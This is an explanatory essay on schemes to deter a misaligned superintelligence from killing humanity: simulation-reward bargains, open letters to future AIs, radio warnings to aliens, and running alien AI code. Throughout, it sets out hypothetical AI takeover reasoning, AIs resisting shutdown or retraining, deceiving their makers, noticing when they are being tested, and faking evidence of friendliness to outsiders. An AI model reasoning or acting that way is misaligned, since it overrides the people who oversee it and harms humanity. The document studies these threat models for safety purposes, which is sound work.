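Turning the number of simulations into odds assumes that the AI gives the same probability to each copy it might be. Matolcsi admits it is unclear whether such counting makes sense in an infinite universe, and some people prefer to speak of the "measure", or weight, of a situation. Matolcsi falls back on the physical planets with fake skies, since it is hard to see why they should have less weight than Earth.

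In comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares argues that the simulations contribute nothing. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all existing worlds doesn't need to work out which copy it is. It can choose one policy for every copy and add up the planets. Sparing Earth loses *c* planets in each failed world and gains *nr* in each successful one, which leads to the same inequality without counting copies. For such an AI, a million simulations that give it ten planets each are worth exactly as much as one that gives it ten million.

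Matolcsi agrees that this holds for an ideal reasoner but would still run the million simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason more like a person and be swayed by the thought that it is probably in a simulation. Spreading the same reward over more simulations would also take very few extra resources.

Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. It could fill the universe with simulations of its earlier self that take little computing power and never reward mercy, to convince that earlier self that mercy is pointless. But by the algebra above, this would work only on an AI that looked only at the odds and ignored the stakes. A simulation that offers no reward gives the AI no reason to act either way, so it drops out of the sum, and the AI still compares a loss of one planet with a gain of ten. To cancel the human offer, a victorious AI would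 have to make a better one with planets of its own. Matolcsi thinks that unlikely, because some people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while to a paperclip maximizer Earth is worth only one planet.

### Why Matolcsi calls it an offer

Nelson's 2007 plan was to shut the simulated AI down if it attacked. Such threats may not work on a very capable AI, because giving in to threats invites more of them, so an agent does better to ignore them all. Matolcsi thinks Soares may be right that a smart AI would refuse to give in, but the main objection Matolcsi raises is moral. Matolcsi believes it is wrong to set out to give another agent the thing it least wants, even if that agent has no feelings.

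The design therefore tries to leave every simulated AI better off than if nobody had created it. An AI that cooperates gets planets it could not otherwise have, and one that refuses can still retire to its server. A paperclip maximizer should prefer that the simulators exist, because they turn some of humanity's planets into paperclips.

Soares answers that this is not true of every AI. An AI might care about its own experiences, averaged over all its copies. Every copy would conquer a universe if there were no simulations, but with them most copies end up with ten planets or a server. This AI would prefer that nobody had run the simulations, and nobody would run them if it were known to ignore them, so it ignores them. Matolcsi replies that the offer is meant for AIs that want paperclips. According to Soares, the deal then depends entirely on whether humans can offer enough.

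### AIs with smaller ambitions

Unlike a paperclip maximizer, which always wants another planet, some AIs might want only to survive, to protect the signal that rewards them, or to finish a large but limited task. Such an AI would gain little from one more planet and would lose everything if the simulators switched it off, so Matolcsi thinks people could ask it for much more than their lives.

Under the deal, the AI would build a successor that shares human values and hand over power to it. The successor could have a built-in rule to protect the old AI and leave it room to finish its task. A simulated AI that complied would be certain to survive or reach its goal. One that merely spared people would have a 50 per cent chance, decided by a coin flip, and one that needlessly harmed them would have at most a 25 per cent chance.

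Suppose a real AI is certain to survive if it spares people but keeps power, and has a 99 per cent chance if it hands power over, because the successor might not keep its word. In a simulation, its chance is 50 per cent if it only spares people and 100 per cent if it hands over power. Handing over power then gives it the better overall chance of survival if it thinks there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that it is in a simulation.

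Matolcsi's deal also rewards AIs that don't seize power, because otherwise it would give AIs a reason to seize it. If a highly capable simulated AI chooses not to scheme and lets its makers train its values away, the simulators will save a copy from before the training, revive it and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then gave up power.

This version of the deal looks much more like a threat, since the simulators would switch off AIs that want to live. Matolcsi defends it by arguing that even a 25 per cent chance of survival leaves the AI better off than if nobody had created it.

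Competition is a bigger problem. If an AI would give up a universe because someone might be simulating it, other civilizations can simulate it too and ask for the universe. The AI might also prefer to conquer everything, run many simulations of its own youth and grant the copies eternal life. Matolcsi conceded in the comments that this part of the plan will probably fail, but he kept it in case the first such AI thinks of human simulators before any others. The basic request is safer because an AI with offers from several simulators can give the human ones a planet and still offer the rest of the universe to the others.

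### Who would pay

The deal gives away more planets than it saves, so total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, would reject it. The planets would have to come from people whose values can be satisfied with limited resources. Matolcsi thinks a small fraction of humanity could provide enough planets, perhaps even a few people who had lived through the arrival of superintelligence and remembered being afraid.

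Some commenters asked why a successful humanity should pay an AI to spare us, when people could instead simulate worlds like ours, pull out those who were about to die and give them new lives. On this view, a person is saved if a copy of her lives on somewhere. Matolcsi said that such arguments were probably right and had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism. But he still wanted Earth's society to survive in the ordinary way, and he thought that was easily worth a hundred-millionth of humanity's future wealth.

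The AI also needs to believe that people will keep their side of the deal once the danger is over. Matolcsi worried that a million years after everyone he knew had survived, his future self might decide that the deal wasn't worth ten good planets. He wanted to make a commitment now so that he couldn't talk himself out of it later. One commenter objected that such a commitment has no force, and asked whether an adult would honour a childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi answered that a fairer comparison was a child who solemnly vowed to spend one hundred-millionth of a future fortune on action figures, and that such a child would usually keep the vow.

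The deal can still work if the AI doubts the simulators' promise, but the AI must then assign a higher probability to being in such a simulation. If it thinks the simulators are as likely to break their word as to keep it, ten planets are worth five to it, and that probability must be above one in six instead of one in eleven.

Others warned against any firm commitment, because an agent that commits to trading with minds it cannot see may be open to blackmail. Matolcsi accepted this and weakened his promise. He now promises that if humanity succeeds and he is alive to see it, he will argue for the scheme and, if necessary, put a large part of his own resources into it, unless someone has found a serious new objection by then.

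He also said that he would now describe the deal as insurance. Young civilizations don't know how likely they are to succeed in controlling AI. Each can resolve to bail out those that failed if it succeeds and becomes rich, and can hope that others like it resolve the same. Matolcsi still thinks that most people will find the simulations easier to understand.

### How it could fail

Matolcsi lists ways the plan could go wrong. One is that the simulations may not be convincing enough, though he considers this very unlikely. The best reasons to worry come from *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the danger of superintelligence. It addresses a simpler plan they had heard from AI researchers, which was to train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations so that it is never sure it has reached the real world.

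Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smart AI would see through such a simulation. The real world has simple physical laws and contains a full explanation of how the AI came to exist, and it has far more computing power than the AI needs to run. The world's response to a superintelligence would also be hard to fake. If the AI made a brilliant stock trade, its makers would have to invent a billion reactions, each as intelligent as a human trader's. They also cite the independent evaluator METR, which found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach accordingly.

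These arguments are strong against a company that tries to fool its own AI with present-day computers. They are much weaker against a civilization with superintelligent help and the resources of multiple galaxies. Such a civilization could simulate a billion traders, and could even interfere with the AI's senses and thoughts. The GPT-5 finding also suggests that a possible audience can affect how an AI behaves, and the deal relies on this effect.

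Yudkowsky and Soares have a second objection that does apply to Matolcsi's plan. Even if an AI suspects that powerful beings are simulating its world, it has no reason to think they care what it does to people. They might want it to kill everyone. Matolcsi lists this as the problem of too many possible simulators. The AI might become so unsure of what they want that it ignores them, or it might obey other simulators who are not friendly to us. By the algebra above, simulators who would give the AI ten planets for killing people would cancel an equal number who would give it ten for sparing them, so only the difference between the two groups would affect its choice.

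Matolcsi expects the friendly group to be larger. An AI that wonders who would simulate Earth during the development of advanced AI will probably think first of Earth's descendants. These might be people or misaligned AIs, but people have at least as good a reason as the AIs to run such simulations.

Turchin offers another reason why the possibilities don't cancel out. An AI that spares people can still kill them later, but killing them permanently removes the option to spare them. This might persuade an AI to wait, but Matolcsi needs it to commit to sparing people. Because a promise never to harm people also gives up an option, Turchin's point might not persuade an AI to make one.

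The AI might also not take the idea seriously. Matolcsi imagines it refusing to trade a tangible planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen. He suspects that an AI this unreflective could not carry out the complicated plot needed for a takeover, but admits that some people are very shrewd in politics and would never take an argument about simulations seriously. *Things that could go wrong* (2007), a blog post from the same year as Nelson's promise, already listed an AI whose reasoning departs from ideal probability theory among the kinds that nobody could deter. The post described the strategy as a possible last line of defence, not a first one, and said it was not foolproof.

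Matolcsi thinks an AI with unacceptable goals is a more likely obstacle than some of the others. Because developers train AIs on human writing, an AI might have strong wishes about people or other sentient beings, and giving it ten planets might be an atrocity. The simulators would then look for a substitute. They might offer an AI that loved fox-hunting thirty planets instead of ten, with robot foxes that felt nothing. No bargain would be possible with some AIs, and a real AI of that kind would have no reason to spare us.

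The deal also offers little protection during the takeover. An AI racing its rivals to seize power would lose part of its ten planets for every death, but winning could bring it the universe. If it could reach a hundred billion galaxies, a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of winning would be worth a hundred thousand galaxies. Matolcsi thinks the AI would not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that the deal would not stop it from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to control.

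### Simulating people and AIs decently

The simulators would create worlds that might be full of conscious beings, many of whom would live through a violent takeover. Matolcsi proposes that everyone the simulators create should end up glad to exist. He would prefer the simulated people to be volunteers from outside the simulation playing a part, or else "p-zombies", beings that act like people but have no inner experience. If the AI would notice the difference, he thinks the simulators should create real people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for what they suffered.

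The simulated AI cannot merely act as if it were conscious. If the simulators refused to create conscious AIs, any AI that found itself conscious would know it was real and could do what it liked. Any other scruple the simulators have creates the same problem. Matolcsi considers an AI that is miserable throughout its existence but still wants to go on making paperclips. It might reason that decent simulators would never create anything so miserable, conclude that it was real and kill everyone. Matolcsi would rather accept this risk than create miserable AIs to remove it.

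The reasoning that might persuade an AI that it is in a simulation applies to people too. Matolcsi accepts this and thinks there is a good chance that we live in the kind of simulation he proposes. His main evidence against it is that he is conscious, since if he were running the simulation he would probably have used actors instead of conscious people. He has found no practical consequence beyond ordinary morality, and notes that the AI would be the one being tested in such a simulation.

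### Letters to a future AI

A promise can influence an AI only if the AI knows about it. Matolcsi says he wrote the post mainly to give future AIs evidence that some people intend to keep the promise. Other writers have addressed the AI directly.

Turchin, whose *Message* is the longest such appeal, worries that a young AI could mistake the literature on AI risk for advice, since it describes how an AI might deceive its owners, copy itself across the internet and take over the world. *Message* instead gives the AI several kinds of reasons to behave well. Some are practical, such as that people might be useful as workers or that a cooperative AI might find it easier to get along with other AIs. Others are "Easter eggs", meant to make the AI doubt what kind of reality it lives in.

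Unlike Matolcsi's deal, the main Easter egg has many levels. Turchin tells the AI that it is probably in a simulation that tests its kindness, inside another simulation, with an unknown number of further levels above. An AI that broke out of one simulation could not know whether it had reached the top, so it would always have to act as if someone were watching. Humanity would not have to build a friendly AI first, as it would in Nelson's plan, because any self-improving AI might want to test its successors in the same way. Turchin also includes "philosophical landmines", problems so hard that they might halt an AI forever, and advises the AI not to read that section until it has accepted the gentler arguments.

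Chakrabarti (2025) revised a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. The letter asks an AI that may become humanity's "Successor" to spare people and the natural world they depend on. It suggests that the AI's makers may have hidden safeguards in its mind, that other powerful agents may judge it by how it treated us, and that it may later find a use for us. It also proposes a trade with people in other branches of history. Those people could create many AIs like this one, find out what each would want done in their branch, and do it only for the AIs that would have kept humanity alive.

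Chakrabarti thinks the effort is probably quixotic, and tells the AI that it probably already knows these arguments and can refute them. But an AI can work out arguments more easily than people's intentions, so the most useful lines may be those in which the signatories promise to treat kindly any AI they consider worthy of moral concern, whether in a simulation or in our world.

### Simulators of a stranger kind

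Matolcsi's deal could fail if an AI calculated that humans never succeed anywhere, since no human simulators would then exist to reward it. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a 2025 forum post, proposes making the AI doubt that calculation. Future humans would simulate worlds where logic itself seemed different, editing the inhabitants' minds so that they never noticed the errors. One such world might have a ruling cabal of old ladies who had mastered magic and believed that mathematics proved magic must exist. After some years the simulators would reveal themselves and be more generous to rulers who had treated the weak kindly. A real AI that seemed to have proved that humans always lose could then never fully trust its proof, and might set aside a billionth of the universe for weaker beings in case it was in such a simulation.

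Matolcsi replied that the idea might work but made him nervous, because an AI that doubts logic has little basis for guessing what its simulators want. They might be crystal people who care about rocks, or they might want it to bring new beings into existence instead of sparing the ones it finds. He would start with the partners who are easiest to predict, the people and AIs who won in branches of history that split from ours after ChatGPT came out, and only later include others. The person who proposed the karma tests answered that the universe has room for the AI to be kind to every weaker creature at once, and that this would satisfy most of the wishes simulators might have.

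The forum writer Darklight makes the broadest appeal of this kind in *Why There Is Hope For An Alignment Solution*, calling the Alpha Omega argument a "Hail Mary" and likening it to anthropic capture. In this argument, a new superintelligence, the "Beta Omega", has to consider that an older one, the "Alpha Omega", may already exist. The older one might belong to aliens, time travellers or simulators, and since it has let humans live, it may punish anyone who destroys them. Darklight calculates that if each of the three has an even chance of existing, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one does.

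That figure treats the three possibilities as independent, and the even odds are only an illustration. It also covers only whether such a being exists, and the AI needs to know whether the being would mind how it treats others. Darklight argues that it would, because in repeated dealings agents do best if they begin by cooperating and retaliate only against those who don't. The older being would therefore want to know how the newcomer treats weaker neighbours, and could find out once light from Earth reached it. Turchin, discussing an earlier version of the argument, pointed out that it could backfire, because an AI might conclude that the being in charge of the universe was itself a rogue and try to please that being instead.

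## The case for signalling to aliens, or listening to them

An AI that has taken over the Earth can stop people from publishing anything more, but it cannot recall a radio message that has already left, because nothing can overtake a signal travelling at the speed of light. Some people therefore want to send a message into space while we still can, and others wonder whether we should listen for one instead. Astronomers call listening SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence) and deliberate sending METI (messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence) or active SETI.

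### A call for help

The simplest plan, from the 2023 call for help, is to beam a message at the stars in an artificial language such as Lincos, saying that a hostile AI will soon destroy us and that we need help. Based on the running costs of the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, the author estimates that renting a telescope for a year would cost about $8 million, and that sending a few hundred messages would cost less. A small group could do it within months, without government involvement. The author argues that we would lose nothing if hostile aliens heard the call, because the AI would have killed us anyway.

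Nobody can rent Arecibo now, because the dish collapsed in December 2020. Other transmitters are about as strong, including the Goldstone radar in California, part of the Deep Space Network that NASA uses to talk to distant spacecraft.

Finding rescuers close enough is much harder. If the dangerous AI is ten years away, aliens would have to live within five light years to arrive in time, even if they set off at nearly the speed of light as soon as they heard us. The only star system that near is Alpha Centauri. If they arrived late, they would also have to defeat a superintelligence. One commenter added that the aliens must not be single-minded maximizers themselves or want revenge on everything that came from Earth.

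Some readers thought the rescuers might already be nearby but bound by a rule against interfering, in which case an explicit request could count as consent. Another reader asked what we would do if a tribe that had never met outsiders told us it had discovered fire and was about to die of it. We might teach the tribe to use fire safely, but we might also take it over, or kill its members before the fire spread.

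One reply dropped the hope of rescue but still saw a use for signalling. Any message we send will reach each star before an AI from Earth does, and the AI will know this. If it wants good relations with whoever lives there, it may use a small part of its resources to look friendly, and that might be enough for us to survive.

### A warning meant for the AI to overhear

Miller and avturchin's 2025 proposal centres on broadcasting a warning to aliens. They think a misaligned AI would spread fastest by radioing alien civilizations code or building instructions that would produce a copy of itself and destroy whoever followed them. The broadcast would advise aliens never to run or build anything based on a message from Earth until they had verified that no malicious AI controlled the planet. It would also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and promise that we would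 do the same with their AIs.

Most of this can work even if there are no aliens, as long as the AI thinks there might be. One defender of the plan compares it to shouting out of an open window that Jack is in the room and is going to kill you. You don't know whether any police are in the street, but you hope Jack will think again.

The first way the warning might change the AI's mind is by making a takeover less rewarding. Any attempt carries some risk that people will destroy the AI, and it will accept less risk if it expects forewarned aliens to slow its expansion. This effect is probably weak, because an AI that now expects ninety billion galaxies instead of a hundred billion still has an enormous amount to gain. Only an AI that was already close to undecided would hold back.

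The promise of good treatment should influence the AI more, because it gives up so little by sparing people. The calculation is the same as in the simulation deal. Suppose the AI gives up one planet by keeping us alive, and an alien civilization's goodwill is worth a hundred billion planets. The AI should then spare us if it sees more than about a one in a hundred billion chance that aliens will find out how it treated us and reward it for mercy. As with simulators, though, the possibility of aliens who reward the opposite conduct would cancel some of this incentive, and nobody knows what aliens reward.

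Miller and avturchin also want the AI to be unsure whether aliens have heard us. They would signal first to Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, since aliens on nearby stars have probably noticed us already. An AI that wanted to know whether anyone in Andromeda had heard would have to wait at least five million years for an answer, and might put off killing us until then. The post also suggests that aliens who were secretly watching might think better of a species that had tried to warn others, and that if our world is a simulation, its operators might keep it running for longer if it became more interesting.

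The warning would also arrive before any ship. Over a distance of *d* light years, a message beats a ship travelling at a fraction *v* of the speed of light by *d*(1/*v* − 1) years. For Andromeda and a ship at 90 per cent of light speed, that is about 280,000 years. Miller and avturchin hope the Andromedans would use that time to strengthen their defences and perhaps later avenge us. At 99 per cent, the lead shrinks to about 25,000 years. If the AI sends a malicious signal instead of a ship, the lead is only the time between our broadcast and the AI's takeover, perhaps a few years. The warning then works only by telling the recipients not to trust later signals.

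Commenters doubted that there was anyone to warn. They argued that a warning would help only civilizations at about our level, since more advanced ones would have dealt with AI already, and that a civilization may stay at our level for just a couple of centuries. Defenders replied that the broadcast is so cheap, and the possible gain so large, that even a tiny chance is worth taking. They added that we could ask older civilizations for help instead of warning them.

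### A record the AI cannot recall

*Plan E for AI Doom* assumes that we have lost. Burying tablets in the desert or hiding seeds on the Moon would be useless, because an AI that sweeps the solar system would find them. The paper proposes broadcasting to aliens for as long as the transmitters work. The message would begin with lessons in how to read it, followed by a record of humanity, which might include an honest account of how our attempts to make AI safe failed.

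The record would also set out principles that a kind recipient might share: cooperating with others who can be seen to do the same, refusing to make blackmail threats or give in to them, and counting any mind as a person whatever it is made of. The author admits that stating principles proves nothing, but thinks kind recipients might respond to them anyway.

This plan needs aliens who can read the message, are willing to reconstruct us and are strong enough to survive the AI that follows. If the AI sent a probe at 99.9 per cent of light speed, it would reach a star a thousand light years away only one year after the message. One commenter therefore imagined a friendly civilization that already spans many galaxies and listens for pleas from doomed planets. Our message might reach its frontier between 200 million and a billion years from now.

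### How far a signal carries

Supporters of these plans have mostly asked chatbots whether the signals would get through, and have got conflicting answers. One commenter on *Plan E for AI Doom* reported that about 100 gigabytes could be sent for $10 million over two years. Another reported that the plan would need a large part of the world's power output. Astronomers have published calculations that help settle the question.

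A radio dish concentrates its power into a beam. *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* (2018) gives Arecibo's asteroid radar an effective power of 20 trillion watts, meaning that someone inside the beam would receive a signal as strong as if the dish were sending 20 trillion watts in every direction. The beam was two arcminutes wide, about a fifteenth as wide as the full moon.

Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, use this formula for the distance *R* at which a receiver can pick up a signal:

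*R* = √(*WA* / (4π*kTB* × *S*/*N*))

*W* is the effective power of the transmitter, *A* the collecting area of the receiver and *T* the noise temperature of its electronics. *B* is the bandwidth, which must grow with the bit rate, *S*/*N* is the required signal-to-noise ratio, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Doubling the distance requires four times the collecting area or a quarter of the bit rate.

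Billingham and Benford applied the formula to Cosmic Call 1, a message that a 70-metre dish in Crimea sent in 1999 to stars between 32 and 70 light years away. A similar dish could read it from only three light years away, closer than any star but the Sun. By adding up the energy over four hours, the dish could detect a burst of energy from 108 light years away, but it could not read the message.

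Published distances vary so much because a signal can be noticed from farther away than it can be read. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) asked how far away a twin of our civilization could detect us, assuming an hour of listening with the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a very large radio telescope now under construction. In *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012) assumed a larger receiver, with a square kilometre of collecting area.

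| Transmission | Receiver | What gets through | Distance in light years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo radar, narrow tone | 1 km² array | Presence of a signal | 200,000 | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
| Arecibo radar, wide band | 1 km² array | Data | About 5 | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
| Arecibo radar, narrow tone | SKA | Presence of a signal | 12,000 | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Cosmic Call 1, 100 bits a second | 70-metre dish | Message | 3 | Billingham and Benford |
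| Cosmic Call 1, 100 bits a second | SKA-scale | Message | 19 | Billingham and Benford |
| Cosmic Call 1, summed over 4 hours | SKA-scale | Presence of a signal | 648 | Billingham and Benford |

*How far are Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence after Kepler?* (2016) gives similar figures. It estimates that another Arecibo could detect a beam as strong as Arecibo's from about 3,000 light years away, and the SKA could detect it from 30,000. Miller and avturchin also suggest using the Deep Space Network. Sheikh and colleagues estimate that its ordinary spacecraft signals could be detected from only 65 light years away, but that looks too low. They start from a 70-metre dish and a 400-kilowatt transmitter but arrive at an effective power of under a billion watts. Billingham and Benford's formula for the gain of a dish gives about 500 billion watts, which would raise the distance to about 1,500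 light years.

One commenter asked Miller and avturchin whether listeners in Andromeda would need an antenna the size of a solar system. The reply was that METI theorists probably had such calculations. Billingham and Benford's formula gives a collecting area of about a million square kilometres, roughly the size of Egypt, to read one bit per second in Andromeda. This assumes a transmitter with Arecibo's effective power, a noise temperature of 20 kelvin and a signal ten times stronger than the noise. At that rate, a warning of 2,000 characters would take about four and a half hours to send. The beam would be about 1,450 light years wide on arrival, so it would cover millions of stars.

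A short warning to Andromeda is therefore possible, but only if someone there has built an antenna the size of Egypt and has it pointed at us, on the right frequency, when the message arrives. A two-year broadcast could be heard for only two years at any given place. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that effective messaging means transmitting for at least hundreds or thousands of years, and people who expect a takeover soon don't have that long. Sheikh and colleagues also warn that narrow signals could smear out over distances beyond about ten thousand light years, an effect their own figures don't include.

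The same calculation probably explains why the chatbots disagreed about Plan E. Sending 100 gigabytes in two years requires about 12,700 bits per second. At a billion light years, a listener would need a collecting area equal to a disc about 50 million kilometres across, a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Receivers anything like ours could not pick up the signal, but a civilization that fills galaxies might well build one that large, so a chatbot told to assume such a civilization could call the plan feasible.

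If listeners are no better equipped than we are, the sender has to pay for a powerful beacon. Billingham and Benford estimate that one with a range of 1,000 light years would cost $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses and $6.8 billion if it ran continuously.

### How near anyone is

The best-known estimate of the distance to our nearest alien neighbours comes from the economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby aliens". Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, define these as civilizations that spread at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and don't die out unless others displace them. Once they occupy a region, no civilization like ours can arise there.

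The model tries to explain why we are here so early. Suppose that life has to get through several very unlikely steps to reach our level. The chance that a planet completes *n* such steps by time *T* then rises as *Tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth has a million times the Earth's chance. Since many stars will far outlive the Sun, nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby aliens will soon have taken everything, so anyone who evolves on an empty-looking planet has to do so before then.

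They estimate the expansion speed from the fact that we see no such aliens. If grabby civilizations spread slowly, we would be able to see their territories, and most would look much larger than the full moon. If they spread at close to the speed of light, we would meet them soon after first seeing them. *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, describes such a civilization as a sphere that nobody can see until its thin outer shell has reached them, with the rest close behind.

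On these assumptions, grabby aliens already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and we or our descendants would meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, so they could not rescue us this century. They suit Plan E much better, because its recipients can take as long as they like, but at that distance only the enormous receivers would work.

Nearer listeners would have to be quiet aliens, who stay at home or leave no visible mark. Hanson and colleagues argue that these are rare too. If grabby civilizations begin as quiet ones, there would have to be more than about 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one for us to expect that another has ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million, assuming each lasts a million years. Andromeda is a large galaxy much like ours, so its prospects should be similar. A ratio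 that high would also be bad news for us, because it would mean civilizations like ours almost never expand.

The 2023 plan would have almost no chance of working even if the galaxy contained one other active civilisation. If that civilisation were equally likely to be at any of a hundred billion stars, the chance of it being at one of the three in Alpha Centauri would be three in a hundred billion.

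Critics have challenged the model's assumption about unlikely steps, and Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites this dispute and drops the assumption. In this simpler model, each galaxy has a constant chance of producing something that spreads and makes other galaxies uninhabitable, such as self-copying probes. If these spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one origin per million galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. At nearly the speed of light, one per billion would do. Given Kipping's figure for the density of galaxies, origins would still be vast distances apart without the disputed assumption, about 1.5 billion light years in the first case and ten times that in the second.

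Neither model rules out a civilization that spreads without leaving a trace. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry in space could be hard to see, and recommends searching for alien objects and faint signs of technology as well as for huge energy use. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence about who is nearby. Hanson and colleagues accept a version of this, noting that if alien territories look only slightly different from empty space, the expansion speed could be lower than they estimate.

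### Whether the wrong people might hear

Most of the published worry about METI has nothing to do with AI. Billingham and Benford cite Stephen Hawking's comparison of humanity after alien contact to the peoples of the Caribbean after Columbus landed, and they call for a moratorium on messages until there is an international consensus. In the discussion of the warning broadcast, one person objected to waiting for agreement, replying that people have argued about METI for decades and that agreement would take many years, whereas someone with a private transmitter could act alone. That person would then be deciding for everyone, though everyone has a stake in the decision.

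Miller and avturchin answer that anyone able to hurt us almost certainly knows about us already, because the Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. They add that by the time anyone responds to the message, we will almost certainly have a superintelligence to defend us or speak for us. Our ordinary transmissions are also stronger than most of our messages. Haqq-Misra and colleagues find that radars are the strongest signals we send, and *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* counts the thousands of beams from Arecibo's radar, a million times as intense as our usual leakage, as effectively messages.

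A common objection to both broadcasts was that if anyone who could hurt us already knows about us, so does anyone who could help. This is only partly right. With a square kilometre of antenna, aliens up to about 50 light years away could tell from our television signals that somebody lives here, but not that we are afraid of our own AI. To learn that, they would need probes close enough to read our internet, much of which is encrypted. A deliberate message could therefore tell distant astronomers something new, but not visitors already in the solar system.

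Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely an AI takeover is. If *p* is the chance of a fatal takeover, *r* is the chance that the broadcast brings rescue when one is coming, and *h* is the chance that it brings an attack when one is not, then broadcasting improves our odds of survival if *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*. When *p* is 50 per cent, rescue must be more likely than attack. When *p* is 95 per cent, rescue need only be more than a nineteenth as likely as attack. One commenter thought that nobody who put the chance of doom below 99 per cent should send the call for help, which amounts to assuming that attack is 99 times as likely as rescue. Another replied that this ratio is unknown.

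One reply under the warning post argued that either dangerous AI is impossible and aliens are near but slow, in which case METI is dangerous, or superintelligence is coming soon and aliens are far away, in which case the danger is on Earth and the aliens hardly matter. In the second case, though, hardly any aliens are close enough to help either, so the broadcast could work only through the AI's fear of being overheard.

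### Whether anyone needs to transmit

Some critics thought that the transmission itself would change nothing. A superintelligence would know that aliens might exist whether or not we sent a signal, and it could read about the idea on a forum. It could also calculate, better than any chatbot of 2025, who could have heard us. If almost nobody could have, a broadcast should barely influence it.

Unlike a forum post, a broadcast would be out of reach of an AI that later took control of the Earth. The AI would control any further messages from Earth, and could tell distant civilizations that something else had killed its makers or that they had handed over power willingly. A warning that had already left would make that story harder to believe. Supporters therefore expect the AI to put more effort into seeming friendly, and the surest way to do that would be to keep us alive and well. This matters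 only if the AI expects to meet somebody who heard the warning. Such a meeting may be hundreds of millions of years away, so the AI might also expect to be able to fake the evidence by then.

Most of the plan's value may therefore come from writing down the rule that AIs which spare their makers deserve better treatment. This takes almost no effort and puts the rule where a future AI will find it. Transmitting it adds a small chance of real witnesses, but looks strange to most people.

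### Running a message from aliens

Paul Christiano's idea is to listen for aliens rather than signal to them. A message from space might contain a program for an AI. Normally we should refuse to run it, but a civilization about to build a misaligned AI has less to lose. If the senders' AI is also misaligned, we are no worse off than we were going to be. If it is friendly to the senders, Christiano thinks we should be content for it to take over the Earth, since we might have been in their place. Their values might still not suit us. Miller and avturchin call listening "a plausible Hail Mary" on these grounds.

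Whether to run the alien program depends on how bad our prospects are without it. If *p* is again the chance that our own AI kills us and *f* the chance that the alien program is friendly enough to let us live, running it improves our chance of survival only if *f* is greater than 1 − *p*. At a *p* of 95 per cent, *f* must be above 5 per cent, and at a *p* of 50 per cent, it must be above 50 per cent.

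Such a message can reach us only if we are in the region that the senders' signals have reached but their ships have not. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the first draft of the video script *Could a single alien message destroy us?*, has calculated the size of this region. If a civilization spreads at 90 per cent of light speed, its territory fills 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, of the sphere its signals have reached, leaving 27.1 per cent where people could hear it before it arrived (Barnett's post gives 28.1, a subtraction error). At 99 per cent of light speed, only about 3 per cent is left. Barnett cites an estimate by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that fusion rockets could reach 80 per cent of light speed, and that launching probes electromagnetically could raise this to 99 per cent. Christiano doubts that we know enough physics to be 90 per cent confident of speeds above 0.9 times that of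 light.

Barnett sees two reasons to think that no message is waiting. If an expanding civilization were close enough for us to hear, we should probably be able to see its territory, and it could easily build a beacon that we would already have noticed. A message could still be waiting if the senders designed it so that only civilizations at a certain stage can detect it. Radio astronomers first picked up signals from space in 1932, before anyone had a computer that could run an alien program. If the message had been detectable then, people would have had years to study it before they could run it, so a sender who wanted to trick us would do better to wait until we had the computers.

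That is also the kind of sender to worry about. A civilization that wants to conquer its neighbours has an obvious motive to broadcast programs that do the conquering, while a kindly one might not bother. Such a program could come with a promise to cure disease and end poverty, and people would run it themselves, so it would not need to break into a telescope. Bruce Schneier's *Malware from Space* (2018) quotes a paper that found nobody could be certain of making a complex alien message safe.

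Billingham and Benford saw no innate risk in listening beyond culture shock, whereas Barnett considers it more dangerous than sending. Barnett is 99 per cent confident that at least one of the reasons not to worry is sound. If all of them fail, Barnett sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that SETI causes human extinction within a thousand years. The overall risk is then 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, an estimate Barnett calls "highly non-robust". Turchin, in *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, put the risk at about 1 per cent, but agreed with Christiano that starting an alien AI might be reasonable if extinction looked very likely anyway.

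The bet makes sense only as a last resort, but nobody has made sure it would be used that way. Barnett reports that the SETI Institute's protocol calls for researchers who confirm an alien signal to publish it in full, along with the data. Anyone with a large enough computer, including people who saw no danger in either AI, could then run the program years before the situation was desperate enough to justify it. Barnett would like a review process that keeps a suspicious message private at first, and Christiano's plan would need one too.

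## Whether a rescuer could and would pay

A misaligned AI will spare people in return for a reward only if someone can give it more than it loses by sparing them, and the reward depends on what it does. Soares focused his 2022 essay on the second condition.

### Why a clever AI is not a generous one

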